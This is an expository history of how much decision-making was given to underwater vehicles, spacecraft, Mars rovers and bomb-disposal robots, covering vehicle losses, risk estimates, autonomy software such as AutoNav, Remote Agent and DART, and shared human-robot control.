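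When the team returned to listen for Autosub2 six hours into its mission, its beacon was chirping every minute. The vehicle had stopped 17.5 km from its starting point and 194 metres to the side of its planned line. In trials it had travelled at about 6 km an hour. At that speed it would have reached the spot in about three hours, so it had probably been stuck for another three before anyone knew. A second set of measurements five days later gave the same position, within the margin of error.

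Learning of the failure sooner would not have helped, because the ice above Autosub2 was about 250 metres thick. Griffiths and Trembanis thought that an ROV might reach a vehicle a few hundred metres from the ice edge, and that a crew might drill down to one further in, at great cost. The team abandoned Autosub2.

A board of inquiry could not examine the vehicle either, and it considered an abort command and a loss of power equally likely causes (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). The beacon's release did not show which had occurred, because the beacon would have dropped after an abort command or if its release circuit had lost power. If an abort was the cause, the rule that protects vehicles in open water trapped Autosub2 against the ice. Its program allowed it to turn back early if it met an obstacle, and doing so would have been a better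 response to any fault that left it able to steer.

The board judged it 52% likely that the fault arose in manufacture or assembly, 25% in maintenance, 14% in design and 7% in operation. The exact figures mean little, because they are expert judgements about a vehicle nobody could inspect. The recommendation to take more care with connectors and wiring has better support, because Autosub3 aborted a trial in July 2005 after a network failure, and later tests found badly crimped joints throughout its wiring.

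The team knew the work was dangerous. Fazackerley (2005), in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, reports that they had not insured the £1.5 million vehicle because replacing it would cost less than the premium. The board accepted that the team's engineering was sound, but called the lack of formal risk assessment in design decisions a major management weakness.

### Putting a number on the next dive

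After the inquiry, Griffiths and Trembanis helped develop such a procedure. The vehicle's owner first decides what probability of loss is acceptable, considering the vehicle's cost, how much use it has had and the owner's willingness to take risks. The owner then compares that probability with an estimate of the actual risk. For Autosub3, the director of the oceanography centre in Southampton was responsible for the decision.

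The estimate starts with the vehicle's past faults. Experts judge how likely each fault would have been to cause the loss of the vehicle in a given environment. In a worked example, a software bug had left an earlier Autosub going round in an oval 34 km into a mission in the North Sea. An expert put the probability of losing the vehicle to such a fault at 0.001 in open water, 0.003 near a coast, 0.1 under sea ice and 0.7 under an ice shelf.

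*A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* gives the formula that combines these judgements into a chance of surviving to a given distance:

S = (1 − P₁/n₁) × (1 − P₂/n₂) × …

Each fault that appeared before that distance contributes one factor, 1 − P/n, where P is the judged probability that the fault leads to loss and n is the number of recorded missions still running when it appeared. If 20 missions had gone at least 34 km, the software bug would multiply the chance of survival by 1 − 0.7/20 = 0.965 under an ice shelf and by 0.99995 in open water.

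Ten experts from outside Britain assessed 63 faults and incidents from Autosub3's record in all four environments. They often split into optimists and pessimists, and averaging their answers hides this. The record also came from a single vehicle whose engineers kept repairing the faults they found. Even so, under the procedure a named person had to compare a stated risk with a stated limit before the dive.

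The results supported the decision to send Autosub3 under Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in 2009, where it travelled 510 km, according to Marine Technology Magazine (2022). One successful campaign can't show that the estimate was right, and vehicles can still be lost. The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf* reports that a Swedish vehicle, Ran, was lost at Thwaites Glacier in 2024.

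### ABE and Nereus

WHOI lost ABE off Chile on 5 March 2010, on its 222nd research dive. *Pioneering Deep-Sea Robot Lost at Sea* (WHOI, 2010) reports that the vehicle reached the seabed at about 3,000 metres, dropped its descent weights and levelled off before both of its acoustic transponders went silent. The crew could only keep calling it and search the surface for its flashing lights and radio signal.

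ABE had several independent systems for returning to the surface. If three such systems each fail once in a hundred dives for unrelated reasons, all three fail together once in a million dives. Backup systems give much less protection against a single fault that can destroy them all. The team thought that one of the glass spheres that kept ABE afloat had probably imploded and shattered the others, destroying the return systems and the means of communication.

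The 15-year-old vehicle had come out of retirement for the expedition because Sentry was in use elsewhere. WHOI had often sent it to remote areas where no other equipment could have rescued it, and later called this a risky strategy that had paid off.

Nereus, which WHOI built in 2008, could swim freely as an AUV or work as an ROV. It carried batteries, so in ROV mode it needed only a thin optical fibre for data. On 10 May 2014, local time, it was working as an ROV 9,990 metres deep in the Kermadec Trench, northeast of New Zealand. In WHOI's *FAQ* (2014), chief scientist Timothy Shank recalls that the pictures from all five cameras went black at once.

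People in the control room gasped, but they did not yet think they had lost the vehicle. The screens had gone black at the end of every dive on the expedition, usually because the crew cut the fibre before bringing Nereus up. The fibre could also break by accident. The crew next signalled the vehicle by sound to drop its weights, but this time it did not respond. As one more safeguard, the wires holding the weights would dissolve without any command, one set after 30 minutes and a second after six hours. The crew posted lookouts for the times when Nereus should have surfaced. Shortly before the second of those times, Shank saw white pieces of the vehicle floating past the ship.

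Nereus had probably imploded too. Its operators had live video until the end, but it gave them no warning, and when the screens went blank they could not tell whether they had lost the fibre or the vehicle. A cable therefore does not guarantee that operators will know about a failure in time, and these losses are poor evidence that autonomy itself was dangerous. In all three cases, recovery after contact was lost depended on devices that people had designed long before the dive.

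Nereus was insured, and WHOI put the cost of replacing it at $3.1 million. WHOI's *Robotic Deep-sea Vehicle Lost on Dive to 6-Mile Depth* (2014) describes the vehicle's purpose as "high-risk, high-reward research". WHOI accepted much less risk with people, and would not use the crewed submersible Deepsea Challenger in place of Nereus because WHOI's own rules and its insurers required outside certification that the craft did not have.

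### Mindell's three myths

In his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell used this history, along with that of aircraft and spacecraft, to challenge common ideas about automation. Hathaway, in a review of the same title, quotes his definitions of three myths. The myth of linear progress is that people first do a job in person, then do it remotely through a machine, and finally leave it to robots that need no one. The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one for one. In practice, they change the work and often add to it. The myth of full autonomy is that robots can operate entirely on their own.

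He also told IEEE Spectrum that when machines leave the laboratory, "autonomy gets tempered by human judgment and experience", and that this happened in every one of the 30 to 40 examples in his book. In MIT News' *Robots and us*, he says that underwater vehicles work better with even a little communication, and that better links had made fully automatic ones less useful. His ideal is a "perfect 5", the middle of Sheridan's ten levels, with people able to turn the automation up or down.

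ABE did not replace Jason, because it could map the seabed but not collect animals from it. Nereus could operate without a cable, but its team used it only as an ROV throughout the 2014 expedition because they needed to choose what to film and collect. In 2012 WHOI had also tested a way for people to control Nereus without a cable, using light sent through the water. Jason's control van held far more people than a small submersible could.

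The evidence from Autosub is more mixed. Nobody was watching the vehicle after 08:28 on the day it was lost, so automation had removed the pilot's job. But the team had more to do before and after the dive, and by the end of the cruise they had still not finished the software needed to process the vehicle's sonar data.

### Vehicles that gained decisions

The claim about leaving the laboratory fits AUVs less well. *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (2008) describes a 144 km mission by Autosub2 off northeast Greenland in August 2004. On the way back, the vehicle encountered a deep ridge of ice that had drifted across its route. It made three attempts, found a way around and continued to the ship. The crew could not have steered it past the ridge from that distance.

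ABE also began to make more decisions itself while in regular use. *Techniques for Deep Sea Near Bottom Survey Using an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Yoerger, Jakuba and colleagues, 2007) reports methods for following terrain and for automated nested surveys, in which a vehicle covers an area coarsely and then examines selected parts in more detail. With Jason, the chief scientist sat behind the pilot and made this kind of decision about where to look more closely.

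On the opposing reading, vehicles without cables, at least, gradually became more autonomous. As the software improved, their operators left more decisions to it during the dive, and ROVs remained in use because they did different work. Mindell could reply that people still wrote the software, chose the route and, in Autosub's case, gave the final command to start. That is true, but people set the goals of every machine, so this argument makes full autonomy a myth almost by definition and rules out any underwater vehicle as a counterexample.

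His argument is stronger if limited to places where communication is possible. When a useful link to a robot is practical, people tend to use it, as Nereus's team did. Under an ice shelf it isn't, and the machine has to make more decisions itself or stay out. How far a field moves toward autonomy therefore depends on its communication links as well as its software.

About 75 days after Mindell's book appeared, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in a blog post, *Missing Engagement*, that he had looked through dozens of reviews without finding a thoughtful reply from anyone who expected rapid automation. Google had already given a practical reply. Goldberg recounts that it removed the steering wheel from its self-driving cars after finding that human drivers trying to take over were the least reliable part. Bainbridge had seen the same weakness in human supervisors, but wanted them to keep practising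 their skills.

Mindell considered this a mistake, and expected fully driverless cars only in controlled places such as campuses and military bases. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since carried paying passengers through several American cities with nobody at the wheel, although its cars can still signal remote staff for guidance.

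## 1993 to 2020: spacecraft and rovers that make some of their own decisions

Unlike the operators of a vehicle under an ice shelf, space agencies can usually contact their robots, but every exchange involves a delay. In April and May 1993, German engineers tried to work around this delay with ROTEX, a robot arm inside the Spacelab laboratory on the space shuttle Columbia. Signals took five to seven seconds to make the round trip because they passed through several satellites and computer centres.

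### ROTEX and the predictive display

The operators on the ground used a predictive display, a computer simulation of the arm and its surroundings. When an operator moved the controls, the simulated arm moved immediately and the real arm made the same movement a few seconds later, so the operator could start the next movement without waiting to see the real arm move. By Ferrell's formula, ten waits with a six-second delay add about a minute to a task, and a good simulation removes most of those waits.

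Hirzinger (2015), an engineer at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes two control loops. The loop on the ground used simulated sensor readings, while the loop on board used real ones, so the arm could correct small differences between the simulation and the actual scene. Data from the arm also updated the simulation. According to DLR's *ROTEX (1988–1993)*, operators could teach the arm a task entirely in simulation, and the arm would later carry it out using its real sensors. Brooks, by contrast, had needed a real arm to teach SUPERMAN.

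The operators worked faster, but they were watching a prediction. If the real arm knocked a part loose, the display would keep showing the part in place until new measurements arrived.

In the best-known experiment, the arm caught an object floating freely inside its work area. This required predicting the object's movement as well as the arm's. For an object drifting at a steady speed, the prediction is

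x(t + T) = x(t) + v × T

Here x(t) is the object's position in the latest picture to reach the ground, v is its velocity, and T is the round-trip delay. An object drifting at 2 cm per second moves 12 cm in six seconds. If the estimate of its speed is off by 10%, the hand misses by 1.2 cm.

On 3 May 1993, the operators steered the robot's hand until its cameras could see the object, then switched to automatic control. Computers on the ground analysed the pictures and guided the grasp, which took about 11 seconds. Fagerer (1994) calls the ground team a combined human and robotic task force. The operators decided when to hand over control, but a delay of at least five seconds left them little chance to correct the grasp once it began.

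### A day's work on Mars

ROTEX worked in a space that its engineers had built and measured. Nobody has such an accurate model of the ground on Mars, where the delay can be 400 times longer. NASA therefore controlled Spirit and Opportunity, two rovers that landed in January 2004, with command sequences that usually covered a whole Martian day, or sol.

*A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) describes the routine. In the afternoon, the rover sent its pictures and readings to an orbiter, which relayed them to Earth. The team then had about ten hours to prepare the next commands while the rover slept.

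Scientists and engineers first met to choose the day's activities, within limits on energy, time and memory. A planning program helped staff arrange these into a schedule and predicted how much power it would use. Meanwhile, specialists called rover planners wrote the commands for driving and moving the arm. They built a three-dimensional model of the terrain from the rover's pictures and rehearsed the movements on a simulated rover.

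The team met again to inspect the schedule and the rehearsed movements, and once more to approve the finished commands. Staff then combined the commands, and a simulation checked them for timing errors and violations of flight rules, the standing limits that protect the spacecraft. The team could formally waive a rule if it did not apply in the circumstances, or if breaking it would reduce the danger to a rover already in trouble. After a final inspection, they sent the commands to Mars, usually after 9:30 in the morning local time.

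The people in charge thus had almost complete authority until they sent the sequence and very little during the drive. They knew the terrain only as far as the cameras had seen it the day before. Responsibility for a bad command was shared among the several groups that had written, rehearsed and approved it.

The routine was exhausting because a sol is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, so a team working on Mars time started 40 minutes later every day. NASA had expected the rovers to last only 90 sols, and when they kept going, the team moved to weekday shifts on Earth time. Some plans then had to cover two or three sols but could include only one drive, so the rovers did less each week.

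### How Sojourner avoided rocks

Sojourner, which landed in July 1997, was the first rover to steer itself on Mars. It weighed 11.5 kg and had a 2 MHz processor. *Sojourner on Mars and Lessons Learned for Future Planetary Rovers* (Wilcox and Nguyen, 1997) explains how it worked. A driver on Earth marked destinations in stereo pictures taken by the stationary lander. The rover then drove 6.5 cm at a time, stopping after each step to project five laser stripes onto the ground. On flat ground, the stripes appeared in known places in the camera image. If they appeared elsewhere, the ground was uneven, and the computer calculated a rough map of heights.

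If the map showed an obstacle on the left, the rover turned right until it found a gap at least as wide as itself. If the gap was too narrow to turn around in, the rover drove straight down the middle. If it met another obstacle before it had room to turn, it backed out the same way and looked for another gap. The attempt ended if it exceeded a time limit.

The drivers used this ability sparingly. For most of the first 12 sols they sent simple commands to move or turn, because the ground near the lander was almost free of obstacles. On sols 24 and 33, Sojourner first showed that it could handle rocky ground.

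Sojourner tracked its direction poorly. Its heading error averaged 6.8%, or about 6 degrees after 90 degrees of turning, enough to put it half a metre off course after driving 5 metres. The drivers corrected its position each day using the lander's pictures, so the errors did not build up. This worked only because Sojourner stayed close to the lander. Spirit and Opportunity drove away from their landers and needed another way to measure their movement.

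### How Spirit and Opportunity chose a path

The main source on the rovers' driving is *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (2007), by Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone of JPL. For each part of a drive, planners could choose which decisions to make themselves and which to leave to the rover. In the most automatic mode, AutoNav, they gave the rover a destination and it found its own way.

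AutoNav used two cameras side by side. A nearby rock shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so the computer could calculate distances and build a map of the ground, divided into squares of 20 cm. Around each square it examined a disc 2.6 metres across, slightly more than the rover needed to turn on the spot. It rated the disc for slope, roughness and the height of any step, and used the lowest rating for the square:

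g = min(g_slope, g_roughness, g_step)

The ratings ran from 0 to 255. If a square scored 200 for slope, 180 for roughness and 20 for a step, its rating was 20, the lowest of the three. Averaging them would have given 133 and could have hidden a dangerous rock on otherwise good ground.

The computer then compared possible paths, normally 96. It added up the weighted ratings of the squares that each path crossed, and favoured paths that led toward the destination or required little change in steering. If the best path scored too low, the rover took pictures in the opposite direction and looked for a path there. If it still found no acceptable path, it stopped for the day.

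AutoNav judged where the rover could safely go, but could not tell whether its wheels were slipping. A separate function, visual odometry, compared pictures from before and after each step of up to 60 cm. The computer found the same features of the ground in both and worked out how far the rover had really moved. The slip is

s = 1 − d / w

where w is the distance the wheels have turned and d is the distance the rover has travelled. A rover that turns its wheels through 60 cm but moves only 6 cm has a slip of 90%.

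### Why planners often drove blind

In the simplest mode, directed driving, planners specified each movement. They informally called it blind driving because the rover did not look ahead. The rover still monitored its tilt and motor currents, and could reject a command that seemed too risky.

| Mode | Speed | What the rover worked out from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Directed driving | up to 124 m per hour | Nothing |
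| AutoNav | 10 to 36 m per hour | Obstacles and a path around them |
| Visual odometry | up to 10 m per hour | Its actual movement |
| AutoNav and visual odometry | about 6 m per hour | Both |

The automatic modes were slow because the rovers had a 20 MHz processor that often took two or three minutes to analyse a pair of pictures. Energy and temperature typically limited driving to one and a half to two hours per sol. Covering 70 metres with AutoNav alone would take between two and seven hours. If planners planned the first 50 metres themselves, the rover could cover them in about 25 minutes, then drive the other 20 metres with AutoNav in about an hour.

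This became the normal method on flat ground. People checked the terrain as far as the pictures allowed, and the rover took over where they could no longer see well enough. On Spirit's sol 109, the planned route went over a ridge 50 metres away. Nobody had seen the ground beyond it, so the rover could continue only by using AutoNav, and it avoided large rocks on the other side.

By May 2005 the two rovers had driven more than 2,700 metres using automatic hazard avoidance. They had driven a little over 10 km in total by that autumn, so they used it for very roughly a quarter of the distance.

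Besides its slowness, planners had other reasons for refusing AutoNav. It recognised hazards only by their shape, so it could not distinguish sand from firm ground. It also planned just a few metres ahead and could drive the rover into a dead end. On slopes, where the rovers often slipped, planners mostly used visual odometry without AutoNav. They marked areas around known hazards as forbidden, and the rover stopped before entering one.

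People also learned from a single bad experience, whereas changing Spirit's software to recognise a new kind of hazard would have taken months. On sol 339, a potato-sized rock jammed one of the rover's wheels, and the team needed a week of cautious movements to get it out. When Spirit reached similar ground more than 100 sols later, planners told it to check for slip. It stopped on sol 454 after detecting more than 90% slip, with two rocks close to falling into a wheel.

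But in the first few months, human planners could take up to ten hours to plan a drive of 20 to 40 metres. Later, they needed only two to four hours to plan a drive of more than 100 metres. They accepted this work, and full responsibility for the rover's safety on a directed drive, because the rover's time was usually scarcer than theirs.

The same limit applied to Curiosity, a larger rover that landed in 2012. On its first autonomous drive, about a year later, it found its own way for about 10 of the day's 43 metres, according to *Mars Rover Curiosity Drives Solo for First Time* (2013). JPL says the rover averaged only 15 to 18 metres per hour when driving itself, because it had to stop to take and analyse pictures. *Driving Curiosity* (Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, 2020) reports an average drive of 28.9 metres over its first seven years, a distance that planners could often check from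 pictures. Faster image processing let Perseverance drive itself more. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rover used its navigation software for 88% of the distance it drove in its first Martian year.

### Spirit's entrapment

Opportunity had already gotten stuck in 2005, when its wheels sank more than halfway into a sand ripple. The rover had crossed earlier ripples without trouble, but the team needed weeks to free it from this one.

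By 2009 Spirit's right front wheel no longer worked, and the rover drove backwards, dragging the wheel (Wagstaff, 2009). That spring its wheels broke through a firm crust into soft sand. The team spent months testing escape manoeuvres with other rovers in a sandbox at JPL before trying them on Mars. Then a second wheel failed. In January 2010 NASA announced that Spirit would stay where it was, and the rover last made contact that March.

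The entrapment is weak evidence for either human or automatic driving. AutoNav could not recognise soft soil, and people could not see it under a crust. Biesiadecki and colleagues had reported a similar problem years earlier, when Spirit slipped 100% on a 16-degree slope but only 20% on a steeper one a few metres away, with no visible difference between them. Visual odometry could measure such slip only after the wheels had reached the bad ground.

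### Choosing rocks for the laser

Scientists also gave the rovers some control over what to study. *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) noted that automatic target selection remained "largely underused" on Spirit and Opportunity. Curiosity came to use a later program, AEGIS, routinely to choose targets.

Curiosity has an instrument called ChemCam, which fires a laser at a rock up to 7 metres away and analyses the light from the vapour. Scientists normally choose the target from pictures. But after a drive, the rover often had time left before anyone on Earth had seen its new surroundings. The AEGIS software used that time to choose a target itself.

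*Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) explains how the software chooses targets. The rover takes a picture, and the software looks for sharp edges that form closed outlines, which are often rocks. It measures each object's brightness, shape and distance, and discards those that are too small or too far away. It then ranks the rest by how closely they match a description scientists set for that run. Other checks prevent the instrument from firing at the rover or pointing its telescope near the Sun.

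After installing the program in October 2015, the team first let it analyse pictures and select targets, and only later let it point the instrument and fire the laser. Scientists began using it routinely in May 2016. By March 2018 it had obtained measurements from more than 130 targets that ChemCam would otherwise have missed. JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* notes that scientists still chose most targets in 2016.

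Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*, report that AEGIS chose the most desired material over 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without it. These figures measure how well the software followed the scientists' preferences, not whether those preferences led to better science. A poor choice wasted little more than some time and a few laser shots at an uninteresting rock, so the decision was easy to delegate.

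### Remote Agent and the deadlock

NASA had tried giving software much wider authority in May 1999, on a spacecraft called Deep Space 1. A program called Remote Agent was given goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the engine, and planned how to achieve them instead of following a detailed sequence. One part made the plan, another carried it out, and a third diagnosed faults by comparing the spacecraft's behaviour with a model. If a fault made the plan impossible, Remote Agent had to make a new one.

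Deep Space 1's operators limited what Remote Agent could do. They prohibited it from switching off the camera, because they worried about the effect on temperatures, and allowed it only about 12 hours of engine thrust. A single command from the ground, or from the spacecraft's separate fault protection, could shut it down. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, say that this tight control helped persuade the project to allow the test.

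Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May. It made a plan, then made another when engineers simulated a camera switch that was stuck on. At about 7 the next morning, the engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the engine on schedule. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The engineers sent low-level commands to find out more about the program's state, then ended the experiment.

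By that afternoon they had found the cause. Two parts of the program ran at the same time, and the programmers had failed to protect a step that one part should have completed without interruption. If events happened in the wrong order, the program reached a deadlock, in which each part waited for a signal from the other and neither could continue.

The error had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*. If each run has the same probability p of failing, the probability of seeing no failure in 3,000 runs is

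(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The tests were therefore good evidence that the error would occur in fewer than one run in a thousand, if conditions in space matched those on the ground. The error appeared on the first flight, which was either very bad luck or a sign that the conditions differed.

The engineers quickly wrote a correction, but the project refused to install it because they had not tested it enough. Instead, they spent the night preparing a new six-hour experiment and a procedure to follow if the deadlock returned. The experiment ran on 21 May with the original program. Remote Agent halted the engine's startup when another piece of software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, but it completed its remaining objectives.

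Nayak and colleagues, who had helped build the program, reported that it met 100% of its objectives. The two runs lasted only 35 hours in total, and most of the faults were simulated. The runs showed that software could plan and carry out a spacecraft's activities, but gave little evidence of how reliably it would do so over months. Five years later, Spirit and Opportunity still depended on people to write and approve their command sequences.

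### DART's collision

NASA made the opposite choice about control with DART, a spacecraft that could not receive commands from the ground. NASA launched it in April 2005 to approach an old military satellite called MUBLCOM. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that the lack of ground commands suited the aim of demonstrating autonomy. DART was in Earth orbit, so the long communication delay that justified autonomy on Mars did not apply.

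Ground staff noticed irregularities in DART's navigation during the first eight hours of its 24-hour mission. As it began its close approach, they saw that it was using far too much fuel, but they could do nothing. About 11 hours into the mission, DART calculated that its fuel was almost gone and moved away. It had struck the satellite nearly four minutes earlier, but nobody on the ground knew that yet. Both spacecraft survived the collision.

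The fuel problem began with the way DART estimated its position and speed. Navigation programs of this kind combine a prediction with a measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain, K, determines how strongly each measurement corrects the prediction. If the measurement and prediction differ by 10 metres, a gain of 0.5 corrects the prediction by 5 metres, while a gain of 0.01 corrects it by only 10 cm. DART's engineers lowered the gain shortly before launch and, under schedule pressure, did not test the change properly.

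When the prediction and measurement differed too much, the program reset itself using readings from a satellite navigation receiver. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, which, uncorrected, would add up to 108 metres over three minutes. The gain was too low for the measurements to correct the error fast enough, so the difference grew until the program reset again, about every three minutes. DART kept firing its thrusters in response to the wrong estimates.

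The team had known about the receiver's error but had never installed the correction. Most of them did not realise the program used the speed reading. Their simulations used a perfect reading, so the tests did not reveal the problem.

The faulty estimates also caused the collision. DART had a sensor that could measure its distance from the satellite, but the program would start measuring distance only after DART passed through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. It therefore had accurate information about the satellite's direction but not its distance. At impact it was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation system calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

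DART's collision avoidance system used the same wrong data, so unlike ABE's return systems, it was not an independent backup. It activated 83 seconds before impact but could not take effective action. The mishap board recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have a completely separate sensor for avoiding collisions.

*A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006) quotes the board's chair, Scott Croomes, as telling reporters that there was "not one single cause". The board also blamed inadequate supervision by NASA, an inexperienced design team that had rejected expert advice, and poor control of software changes. Remote Agent's managers had been much stricter about late changes, rejecting six of the last ten that engineers submitted to their review board before the flight.

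The board's published recommendations do not call for a command link. A link might have prevented the collision, since the ground staff saw signs of trouble before the close approach and could have used it to order DART to keep its distance. But they did not know that DART was about to hit the satellite, so they would have had to give up the mission's main goal based only on fuel readings and navigation irregularities.

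NASA originally accepted DART as a cheap, risky experiment. Its cost then rose from $47 million to $110 million and it became an important step in the agency's exploration plans, but managers did not adequately reassess the risk. The contractor, Orbital Sciences Corporation, had made most of the detailed design decisions. The board wanted NASA to keep more control over such decisions in future and to use this type of contract only for early design work, but NASA headquarters disagreed with the limit on contracts. Outsiders cannot fully check how the board divided responsibility, because NASA withheld the complete report under export control rules.

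## 2007 to 2026: assisted control in bomb disposal and seabed work

Remote Agent and DART each ran a spacecraft for hours without detailed commands from the ground. Engineers working on bomb disposal robots and underwater vehicles mostly had a more limited aim. They wanted the operator to choose a goal, such as a doorway or a valve handle, and the robot to work out the movement.

The US Navy's bomb disposal technology division began an assisted-control programme, Cooperative Robotics, in January 2007, while American teams in Iraq were still steering robots by joystick. *Cooperative robotics* (Del Signore, Czop and Hacker, 2008) explains that the staff demonstrated automatic functions to operators, used focus groups to find out which ones the operators needed, and adapted those to small robots. The functions had to fit the procedures that teams already followed. A robot could take over some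 of the driving, but the team leader would presumably still decide when to send it and when to fire the disruptor.

The Navy also paid for a driving aid from Carnegie Mellon University, described in *EOD Robot Operator Assist* by the university's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC). The operator clicks on a target on a touchscreen, and the robot plans a route and drives itself there. A laser scanner at the front detects obstacles. The screen shows the robot's speed and heading, and the operator can take over at any point.

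NREC also gave the robot a ring of small cameras that showed its surroundings in every direction, and another camera with a laser rangefinder for a closer look. The cameras may have mattered as much as the automatic driving, since Burke's rescue workers had spent more time gathering information than driving. NREC expected the aid to reduce the operator's workload, but its description includes no measurements, so it is unclear which part helped more.

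### The Navy's plan for a modular robot

To make such aids work on robots from different manufacturers, the Navy planned a system called AEODRS. *Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic System (AEODRS)* (Hinton, Zeher and colleagues, 2011) set out a design for three robots: one that fitted in a backpack, one that two people could carry, and a large one that needed its own vehicle. The government would control the standards for connecting parts, and companies could compete to build parts that met them.

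One of these parts was a module for autonomous behaviours, including navigation and complex arm movements. It shared an internal network with the modules for the arm, wheels and cameras, and a master module passed messages between that network and the operator's controller. The Navy could therefore improve the autonomy software without replacing the arm or wheels.

Ryan's *Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic System (AEODRS)* (2017), presented to an industry meeting that March, listed the automatic functions the Navy required and those it only hoped for.

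| Function | Required | Desired |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | A flat map | A three-dimensional map |
| Navigation | Where satellite positioning works | Where it does not |
| Obstacles | Detect them | Avoid them |
| Arm | Move the hand as directed, and change tools | Grasp objects |

The required functions left the riskiest movements to the operator. A robot only had to detect an obstacle, and the operator could decide what to do about it. Grasping, which might mean touching the bomb, was optional. Changing tools was required, but it is easier to automate because the robot carries its own tool rack. Brooks and Sheridan had found that supervisory control helped most with changing tools.

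Moving the hand as directed, which the Navy called "fly-the-end-effector", also relieves the operator of a difficult calculation. Consider an arm with two segments of equal length L, moving in one plane. If the elbow is bent by an angle β from straight, the distance from the shoulder to the hand is

r = 2L × cos(β/2)

If each segment of the arm is 50 cm long, moving the hand straight ahead from 60 to 80 cm from the shoulder requires opening the elbow by about 33 degrees. This also swings the hand to one side, so the shoulder has to turn back by about 16 degrees at the same time. An operator who controls one joint at a time and moves the elbow first would put the hand about 22 cm off the line, where it could hit something beside a bomb. With the automatic function, the operator pushes the hand forward and the computer calculates both angles.

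Ryan told the meeting that autonomy would allow new ways of operating, whereas Cooperative Robotics had kept to the existing ones. He also warned that an intruder could feed a robot false maps, or make an automatic arm mishandle a dangerous device. Encryption would help keep intruders out, but it added delay, made the video less stable and affected operators' reaction times. Signal delay had hardly mattered to bomb disposal teams before, but encryption could make it a minor problem even over a few hundred metres.

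The two larger robots did not reach the teams as planned. *AEODRS Tactical EOD Robotic Program Approved for Engineering and Manufacturing Development Phase* (2015), from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), reports that the Navy approved the medium one for engineering development in August 2015. In October 2017, the Navy cancelled its request for bids on both. NAVSEA's *Advanced EOD Robotic Systems (AEODRS) Increments 2 & 3* (2017) gives no reason except the number of a federal purchasing rule, which covers changes so large that other companies might have bid if they had known about them. Four months later, NAVSEA's *Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic System (AEODRS) Tactical Operations System (TOS) Variant* (2018) announced that the Navy intended to ask for bids again.

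The Navy ended up using robots from other programmes. Seapower's *FLIR receives orders for Centaur UGVs for Navy, Army* reports that the Navy joined an Army programme for a medium robot, which gave all the American services a common machine. Malatesta (2021), in *Expeditionary Missions*, lists that robot for the medium role and the Common Robotic System–Heavy for the large one. This shows that a purchasing decision can delay autonomy regardless of how well the software works, but it is not evidence that the planned autonomous functions failed.

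### Operators and robots in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

While the Navy was planning its robots, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a public competition in remote operation called the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015. Its tasks, such as opening a door or turning a valve, came from the response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The organisers deliberately degraded the communication link, so teams could not rely on steering every movement by live video. At the Finals, only three of the 23 teams finished all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report.

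The teams divided the work between operator and robot differently. The second-placed team, from the Florida research institute IHMC, used a sliding scale of autonomy, so that an operator could take over when the robot got stuck or predicted a problem. Carnegie Mellon's team, which came third, did much the same. Its leader, Tony Stentz, described giving the robot and the operator the parts of the job that suited each of them best. The fourth-placed team, NimbRo, relied more on direct control and had nine people operating one robot during different tasks.

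*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared the teams' methods with their times, attempts and critical incidents. Teams did better when they balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's, and when they combined data from several sensors. But the teams differed in their robots, software and number of operators, so the competition could not isolate the effect of sharing control.

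The DARPA Robotics Challenge showed how much damage an operator's mistake could do. Many of the robots walked on two legs, and a wrong command could make one fall. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that members of one team concluded that work on human-robot interaction was the most cost-effective way to improve performance. They wanted interfaces that would prevent errors and let operators undo the ones they made. An operator can reverse a badly chosen route but cannot undo pulling the wrong wire on a bomb, so prevention matters more in bomb disposal.

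A joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon gave its robot a safeguard of this kind. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes software that monitored for signs of a catastrophic failure and stopped the robot so that a remote supervisor could step in. The team reported that this worked, with the computer detecting the problem and the person finding a way out. Bainbridge would have approved of the automatic stop, but it still left a person to take over at the hardest moment.

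### Twelve experts and four ways to control a robot

Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah at MIT then ran the controlled comparison that the competition could not provide. For *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020), they recruited 12 people with practical experience of remote robots. Six knew bomb disposal work, including three professional EOD technicians, and the other six had operated MIT's robot in the DARPA challenge. The study therefore avoids the reliance on students that Jamieson and Skraaning had criticised.

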